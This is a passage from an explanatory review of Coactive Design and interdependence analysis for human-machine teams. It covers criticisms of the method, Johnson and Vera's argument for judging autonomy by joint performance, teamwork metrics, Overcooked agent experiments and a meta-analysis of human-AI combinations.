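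Centeio Jorge and colleagues also want machines to use the analysis during a task. A robot could explain that it fried the vegetables because it believed its partner was unable or unwilling to. If team members compared their tables, they could discover that they disagree about whether a rule forbids a task. The current version assumes that whoever fills in the table knows every answer, so a robot that is only fairly sure about its partner cannot record its uncertainty.

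### Costs and gaps that users report

The SafeTeam Consortium makes the most detailed criticism of the original method, though it otherwise finds the method appealing. It warns that the initial task analysis takes so much time and money that some organisations may be unable to afford it. The consortium gives no figures, but it decided to build a simpler method, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

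Its next criticism is that the method does not account for what happens after the design is finished. People change how they use a tool, and organisations demand more of them, as in the "law of stretched systems" that Bradshaw and colleagues had themselves cited. A pilot who helps a digital assistant may later get more duties and have less time to help it. The support the designer planned could then become inadequate, and redesigning the system could be expensive.

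The SafeTeam Consortium also points out that the method's diagram has no path from choosing and building a mechanism directly back to identifying relationships. A designer may discover while building the mechanism that a sensor cannot provide the planned information, so the concept has to change. The method does allow a return after the designer evaluates a mechanism's effects, so this gap seems easy to fix.

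The Delft researchers see the trade-off between detail and effort as the central difficulty. A fuller table can support better decisions, but people may not want to complete it. Two participants in their trial doubted that the analysis would suit everyone, because some workers might not be able to sit down and go through it beforehand. Centeio Jorge and colleagues expect the burden to grow as regulations require designers to document more of their decisions.

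The four adaptations reduce the work of the analysis in different ways. Nagy and Miller leave out the alternatives in which a person performs the task. Peterson and colleagues let software recolour the table, but someone must first encode what every aircraft can do under each condition. The SafeTeam Consortium uses general principles and questions, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues infer possible support from joint performance.

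Most of these changes also weaken the columns for supporting team members. Nagy and Miller keep such a column but use it only for people who help the machine. The coloured cells in the air battle aid describe each aircraft's own capabilities. Users may therefore save effort by cutting the part that most clearly distinguishes the table from older methods.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the wider field, finds that studies of how people and machines divide work often assume fixed task boundaries and overlook how teams change. It also calls for a firmer mathematical basis for modelling interdependence. The air battle aid addresses part of the first problem by updating its assessments during a mission, though the tasks stay the same.

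*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) calls the practical implementation of Coactive Design "a complex challenge" because it requires real-time coordination and sophisticated models of shared context. This difficulty concerns the running system, for which IHMC developed joint activity graphs, so a better interdependence analysis table would not remove it.

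### Independent uses and missing comparisons

The weapons, air battle and SafeTeam work came from outside the originators' group. The Delft extension is only partly independent, because Catholijn Jonker co-wrote both it and the 2014 account of Coactive Design. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also thank Matthew Johnson for early discussions of the work. The participants' comments are still useful evidence, but approval from a separate group would be stronger evidence that others can use the method without its developers' guidance.

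*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a recent thesis, stays closer to the method's original use. Coactive Design is a direct motivation for the interfaces through which operators create and supervise robot behaviours, and the thesis draws on an interdependence analysis from earlier work. The system is for expert operators who develop, debug and adapt behaviours on a real robot, so the thesis shows the method influencing a design, but not whether newcomers could apply the method.

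Other researchers cite the ideas without using the table. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) summarises the three requirements as people's ability to observe, predict and direct a machine. That summary omits the machine's side of the original two-way definitions, including its ability to observe people. The omission matters in an office, where, as the paper notes, workers may see monitoring by an AI system as useful support or as supervision. A designer who wants a machine to notice when a colleague needs help therefore has to decide what the machine may observe, as well as what the colleague can see of it.

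Only Peterson and colleagues measured task performance with and without a version of the table, and their participants used it during the work. No published study appears to compare machines or interfaces that similar designers produced with and without interdependence analysis. The applications therefore show that people outside IHMC can adapt the analysis and find it useful for raising questions, but not that it leads to better designs.

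## Judging whether autonomy supports joint activity

Testing whether interdependence analysis leads to better machines requires a standard for "better". The developers of Coactive Design judge a machine's autonomy by how well the people and machines perform together. By this standard, a robot that learns to do more by itself has improved only if that makes the larger activity go better. Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera make the fullest case for this standard in *No AI Is an Island* (2019). Vera was then chief of the Human Systems Integration Division at NASA's Ames Research Center.

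### The argument

The case depends on three premises:

1. Machines work within larger activities that people plan, supervise and use.
2. More autonomy changes how the parties depend on each other, and seldom simply removes the person's part.
3. People want a machine for the sake of what the larger activity achieves.

If all three are true, the worth of a machine's autonomy lies in what it adds to the performance of the whole.

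Airliners illustrate the first premise. They can fly most of a route unaided, and some can land themselves, but pilots set the flight plan, handle the take-off and talk to air traffic control. Johnson and Vera expect people to remain vital to all but the least complex systems. Their comparison of Tesla and Waymo is out of date, however. They pointed out that Tesla had for years been selling cars designed around a driver, while Waymo, which had designed the driver out, had no commercial product. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. The premise doesn't depend on the comparison, since a driverless taxi still has to deal with passengers and other road users.

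The best example of the second premise is planning software that NASA Ames introduced in 2002 for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Mission engineers entered 500 to 700 activities and a similar number of constraints, then pressed a "Plan All" button to fit as much science as possible into the day. The software reordered the activities so thoroughly that the engineers, who nicknamed it "the blender", had trouble checking or changing the plan. They needed to change the plan because the software could not represent every constraint as the scientists understood it.

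The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction added one, but after watching the engineers work, they decided that the algorithm had to change too. The new algorithm still optimised the plan, but moved activities as little as possible from where people had put them. The engineers could then make plans much faster than anyone had anticipated, and NASA used the software on later missions. Automating the schedule had given people the new job of revising it, and changing the display alone did not make that job easy enough.

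Johnson and Vera also cite the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which is automated enough to sail with about 55 people, a third of a frigate's crew. But its crews train for 18 months instead of six, so by these figures the two crews need the same total training, 990 person-months (55 × 18 or 165 × 6). The ship also achieves only about a third of a frigate's mission goals. Johnson and Vera give no source for the figures. They admit they have no data on how much effort the designers put into teamwork, so the ship's troubles may have other causes.

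The third premise does not hold when independence is the goal, as in a research project testing whether a robot can cross a desert alone. It seems to hold for most machines that people buy or deploy.

Johnson and Vera conclude that an intelligent machine needs "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. They expect this need to grow as machines become more capable. Their example is the Roomba. The original model bumped around at random, while the later 980 model maps the room, which also lets it show its owner where it has cleaned.

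In *The Case for Teamwork*, a letter to the same magazine, Cohen, Grosz and colleagues (2019) replied that they and many others had been making the article's case for three decades. They cite existing theories and computational models of teamwork, along with experiments on their usefulness. Their criticism concerns the article's originality and does not undermine its argument.

### Measuring before, during and after the work

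Finishing time or a final score can show how well a team performed, but not why. In their 2015 workshop paper, Johnson and colleagues give the example of two robots that both completed a course in five minutes, although one had twice the top speed of the other. The faster robot made several bad navigation choices, so the slower one navigated better, but the faster one has more room to improve.

Johnson and colleagues therefore propose measures for three phases, each connected to a goal:

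| Phase | Examples of measures | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | How many ways the team can sense an obstacle, and how accurately | Adaptability potential: being able to do the work in different ways |
| Run time | Whether members know what a teammate will do next and who could help right now | Resilience: noticing problems and opportunities, then changing roles, resources or goals |
| Post-activity | Successes, failures, workload and completion time | Robustness: staying effective across tasks, situations and conditions |

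The scheme can also guide an experiment. A researcher interested in flexibility could choose a task that needs little competence, so differences in skill would not hide the effect of flexibility. Robustness is harder to test because testing it requires many runs under different conditions.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, has a similar scheme for testing military teams. It divides 25 team measures into capability, interaction and performance (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021, in *DATAWorks 2021*). Capability is what the team can do when it arrives for the test, and interaction is how its members work together during the mission. The interaction measures include the accuracy of the information they pass on, how they transfer workload, and how control shifts between them.

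Wojton and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities from mission outcomes alone. In one of their examples, a drone finds disaster victims, a ground robot carries them out and a medic treats them. The team might save everyone even though the drone chose poor places to search, because the medic noticed the problem and redirected the drone. Evaluators who counted only survivors would miss the problem, which could matter when the medic is too busy to intervene.

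The briefing calls for quantitative and objective measures but mostly gives definitions. It includes a formula for timeliness (time spent on the task divided by time assigned to it) but none for cohesion or team trust. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, found no agreed set of benchmark measures. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* has since proposed five measures of teamwork for groups with several people and robots, but in 2025 *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* still described a need for standard benchmarks.

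### Two teams with the same time

Suppose an office tries out two versions of the soda robot that are equally good at driving, picking and gripping. Only the second sends its owner a camera picture and accepts her corrections. In the test, the first robot happens to pick the right can. The second reaches for the wrong one, and its owner takes a few seconds to tap the right one on her tablet. Both deliver the drink in about five minutes.

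| Measure | No picture | Picture and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Design time: ways through the task | 3 | 48 |
| Run time: mistakes caught in time | None arose | 1 of 1 |
| Post-activity: time for this delivery | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Post-activity: average time over many deliveries | 9.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The last row uses the earlier success rates, about 53 per cent for the robot alone and 89 per cent if its owner picks out the can. If each trip takes five minutes and the robot tries again after every failure, the average times are 5 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 9.4 minutes and 5 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 5.6 minutes, a difference of nearly four minutes that did not show up in the single test.

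With enough deliveries, this difference would eventually have shown up in the times alone. The other two measures reveal it sooner and show its cause. They also give some warning about untested conditions, such as a dark corridor, where the second robot's owner could help it find its way.

### Counting who relies on whom

Run-time measures often depend on questionnaires or an observer's judgement. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count acts of reliance directly from a record of the work. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and its effects. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different team members in which the first supplies what the second needs:

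effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter and another picks it up. Biswas and colleagues call the interdependence constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks are not just passing it back and forth. They also count offers that the other party ignores.

Researchers applied a measure of constructive interdependencies to AI agents in the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had trained to play with unfamiliar partners using four established methods, which mainly rewarded the team's score. In one kitchen, either player could make soup alone. When agents played there with copies of themselves, pairs trained with two of the methods each scored 120 points, but one pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.82.

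The agents then played with people. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, they failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of the people's offers, depending on the method. In a second kitchen, where neither player could make soup alone, the figure was about 40 per cent. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional.

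The higher correlation is less informative than it looks. In the second kitchen, every soup needs handovers and the count includes only handovers that end in a soup, so the score and the count have to rise together. The best human-agent teams there scored between 4.8 and 5 times the count with each of the four kinds of agent. The measure is more useful where the team can choose whether to hand items over.

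The count also leaves out much of what Coactive Design calls opportunistic interdependence. A warning or progress report usually satisfies no precondition, so a team could exchange a lot of useful information and still have a count of zero. Biswas and colleagues say they deliberately focused on sequential and reciprocal interdependence and plan to cover other kinds.

### When communication fails

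A machine and its operator can stay coordinated when the link between them is down by agreeing in advance on procedures, roles and contingency plans. Johnson and Vera's framework for teamwork includes a stage for this planning before the mission. This is part of an answer to the argument that a machine's independence is what matters because it has to manage alone when it loses contact with its operator.

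For instance, a search drone and its operator might follow an agreed rule that if the drone receives no signal for ten minutes, it will finish its current sector and fly home. When contact is lost, the operator can't see or direct the drone, but can predict where it will be and send another drone elsewhere. A drone that chose its own response might search equally well, but the operator would not know which areas it had covered.

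Agreements only cover what the parties foresaw, so the drone must be able to find another landing site itself if a storm unexpectedly closes the planned one. Relying on messages is also risky, as van den Oever's simulated teams showed. Designers therefore have good reason to make a machine self-sufficient for periods when it may be out of contact. An evaluator can test this by cutting the link and recording how well the machine performs and how accurately its operator predicts what it does.

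### The cost of coordination

Johnson and Vera accept that coordination is "extra work". Wojton and colleagues report earlier findings that team performance follows an inverted U as members intervene more in each other's actions. Some intervention helps, for example by correcting errors, but too much makes performance worse.

The soda robot's owner could easily reach that point. She can work while waiting for a drink but not while watching the robot. If she has to watch each whole trip, she loses 5.6 minutes of work per drink to save less than four minutes of waiting. If the robot alerts her only when it is about to pick a can, and checking takes ten seconds, she loses about 11 seconds per drink.

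A standard based on the whole team's performance should include the human members' time, but evaluators can easily leave it out. Scoring in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, for example, did not factor in the four people who operated IHMC's robot.

### When the machine does better alone

The most serious evidence against joint work comes from experiments that compare it with work by either party alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse than the baseline.

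| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

On average, then, people did better with the AI than alone, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In one of the studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In the same study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

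These results are evidence against assuming that adding a person generally improves a capable machine. They also cast doubt on centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as one side, as an example of successful teamwork. Johnson and Vera note that average players on such teams have occasionally beaten grandmasters, but comparing the team with the computer playing alone is a stricter test.

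The experiments cover only part of Coactive Design. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. An interdependence analysis table would show this as a single team role alternative, with the person as performer and the machine as supporter. Only three experiments gave each party its own subtasks in advance. Their combined result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative or positive. The review also excluded tasks that neither party could do alone, where interdependence is required and a comparison with solo work makes no sense.

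Neither explanations of the AI's output nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference, which is awkward for designers who hope to improve teamwork through observability. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only ten had any condition in which people were told the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials with no practice, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

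The estimate was positive when people received both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.30), although its interval included zero. It was clearly negative when they received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). Feedback made no apparent difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues warn that these are correlations between studies, since none of the experiments varied feedback directly. If the pattern is real, people need to experience a machine's successes and failures before its explanations become useful.

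Berger and colleagues also point out that using a formula to combine independent judgements from a person and an AI has well-documented gains. This resembles Thompson's pooled interdependence, in which each party contributes separately. The best team for some decisions may therefore be one whose members hardly interact.

### What would count against the claim

Judging a machine by the performance of the whole is a standard, so no experiment can refute it. If a machine works best alone, letting it work alone meets the standard. Someone defending the importance of teamwork can also keep widening "the whole" until it includes somebody who depends on the machine. The claim that teamwork matters is useful to a designer only if it leads to predictions that could be wrong.

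One prediction is that if two machines work equally well alone, the one that better supports interdependence will produce better team results. A series of large experiments that found no such difference, even after faults and surprises, would be strong evidence against this prediction. The 2012 Blocks World experiment could not test it because none of its versions combined high autonomy with support for coordination.

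The claim also implies that measures of teamwork provide information that measures of solo ability don't. If a machine's solo score predicted its teams' results on new tasks just as well, evaluators wouldn't need the teamwork measures. Johnson and Vera's expectation that more capable machines need more support can also be tested. The expectation would be false if the makers of mature machines could remove the maps, notices and controls without making anyone's work harder.

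Biswas and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.19 in the optional kitchen as a sign that scores do not measure cooperation, but it could equally mean that cooperation did little to raise the score. In a further trial, they rewarded agents during training for constructive interdependence as well as points. The agents learned to rely on each other more, but their scores stayed about the same. More interdependence is therefore not an improvement in itself, which is consistent with the method's aim of supporting only the relationships that a designer has reason to choose.

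Ignoring a partner did lower the agents' scores when the partner could not adapt. Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a program that always put onions on the counter for the other player to cook. Two of the four kinds of agent never used these onions, and their teams scored nothing. The other two used some and averaged 36 and 43 points. Human partners can often make up for an agent that ignores them, so a good score with people may partly reflect the people's extra effort.

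A fair test would include the machine working alone, and the researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as part of the activity. The soda robot with the camera picture would win if they counted only delivery times, but the silent robot might win if they also counted the work the owner missed while watching the picture. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could support either conclusion.
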